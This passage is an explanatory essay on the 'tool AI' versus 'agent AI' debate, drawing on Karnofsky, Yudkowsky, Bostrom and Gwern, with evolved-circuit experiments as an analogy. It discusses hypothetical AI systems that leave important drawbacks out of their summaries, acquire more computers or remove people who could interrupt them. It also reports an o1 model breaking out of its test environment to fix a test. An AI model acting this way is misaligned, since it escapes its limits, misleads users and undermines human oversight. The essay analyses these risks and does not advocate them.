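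Karnofsky calls such a system a tool and contrasts it with an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. The tool is not instructed to increase the quantity by influencing the user, so he sees no reason to expect deliberate trickery.

Most of the searches in this field were roughly tools that proposed solutions for people to examine. Layzell's program produced circuits for him to study, and the ones that turned out to work as radios did no harm. But Thompson and Layzell also ran every candidate on real hardware before anyone had looked at it. This was safe because a strange circuit could do little damage in a laboratory. If a search for persuasive messages tested each candidate on real people, it would affect them before anyone reviewed the winning message.

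People also can't always check a solution by inspecting it. In his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky imagines asking Deep Blue why it recommends a chess move, where the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a system proposes a DNA sequence that it predicts will make a cancer-curing protein, people may be unable to check for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted.

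Designers could require plans that people can understand, but that requirement would become part of the score and might have gaps too. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Giving that answer would not improve the score if the tool rated plans only by whether they would work if carried out, ignoring how the user would react to the description. But the tool could still leave an important drawback out of its summary.

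*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern, quotes Bostrom's reply at length. Bostrom argues that to solve hard problems, a tool may need a powerful search that also plans its own work, such as where to look first and how to use its computing time. Such a search might come across the idea of acquiring more computers, or of removing people who could interrupt it, and act on it before displaying anything. He concludes that if a tool is likely to develop agent-like behaviour anyway, it would be better to design an agent openly, so that the programmers can see more easily what criteria it follows.

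The evolved circuits support only a small part of this. They show that a search can use things its designers did not treat as part of the problem, such as an oscilloscope or a nearby PC. No genetic algorithm in these experiments changed its own search method, and none could have formed the idea of removing an experimenter.

Gwern argues that people will not be content with tools. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each trade in a high-speed trading system, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's pace, so a rival that removes the person will win. Similarly, in chess games where players could consult programs, human judgement at first helped a lot, but from around 2007 losses increasingly came from human mistakes.

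Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own actions can choose what to learn from. For example, a program that has to locate a threshold to within one part in a thousand needs roughly a thousand random examples, but only ten if it can pick each one to halve the remaining range. Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool by taking no action except to communicate, although this assumes that the agent can learn when acting doesn't help.

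*Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan a tool AI can find may be to have the AI carry out the work itself, since it is one of its owner's most useful resources. The owner can refuse, but will often have good commercial reasons to agree. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies are trying to make their models into agents because users want them. It also cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

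Karnofsky's arrangement works well when people can easily check an answer, as with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, even if they could never have found the answer themselves. For a medical treatment or a business strategy, the only real way to check may be to try it. Gwern's argument is about which systems people will choose, so Karnofsky may still have been right about which are safer.
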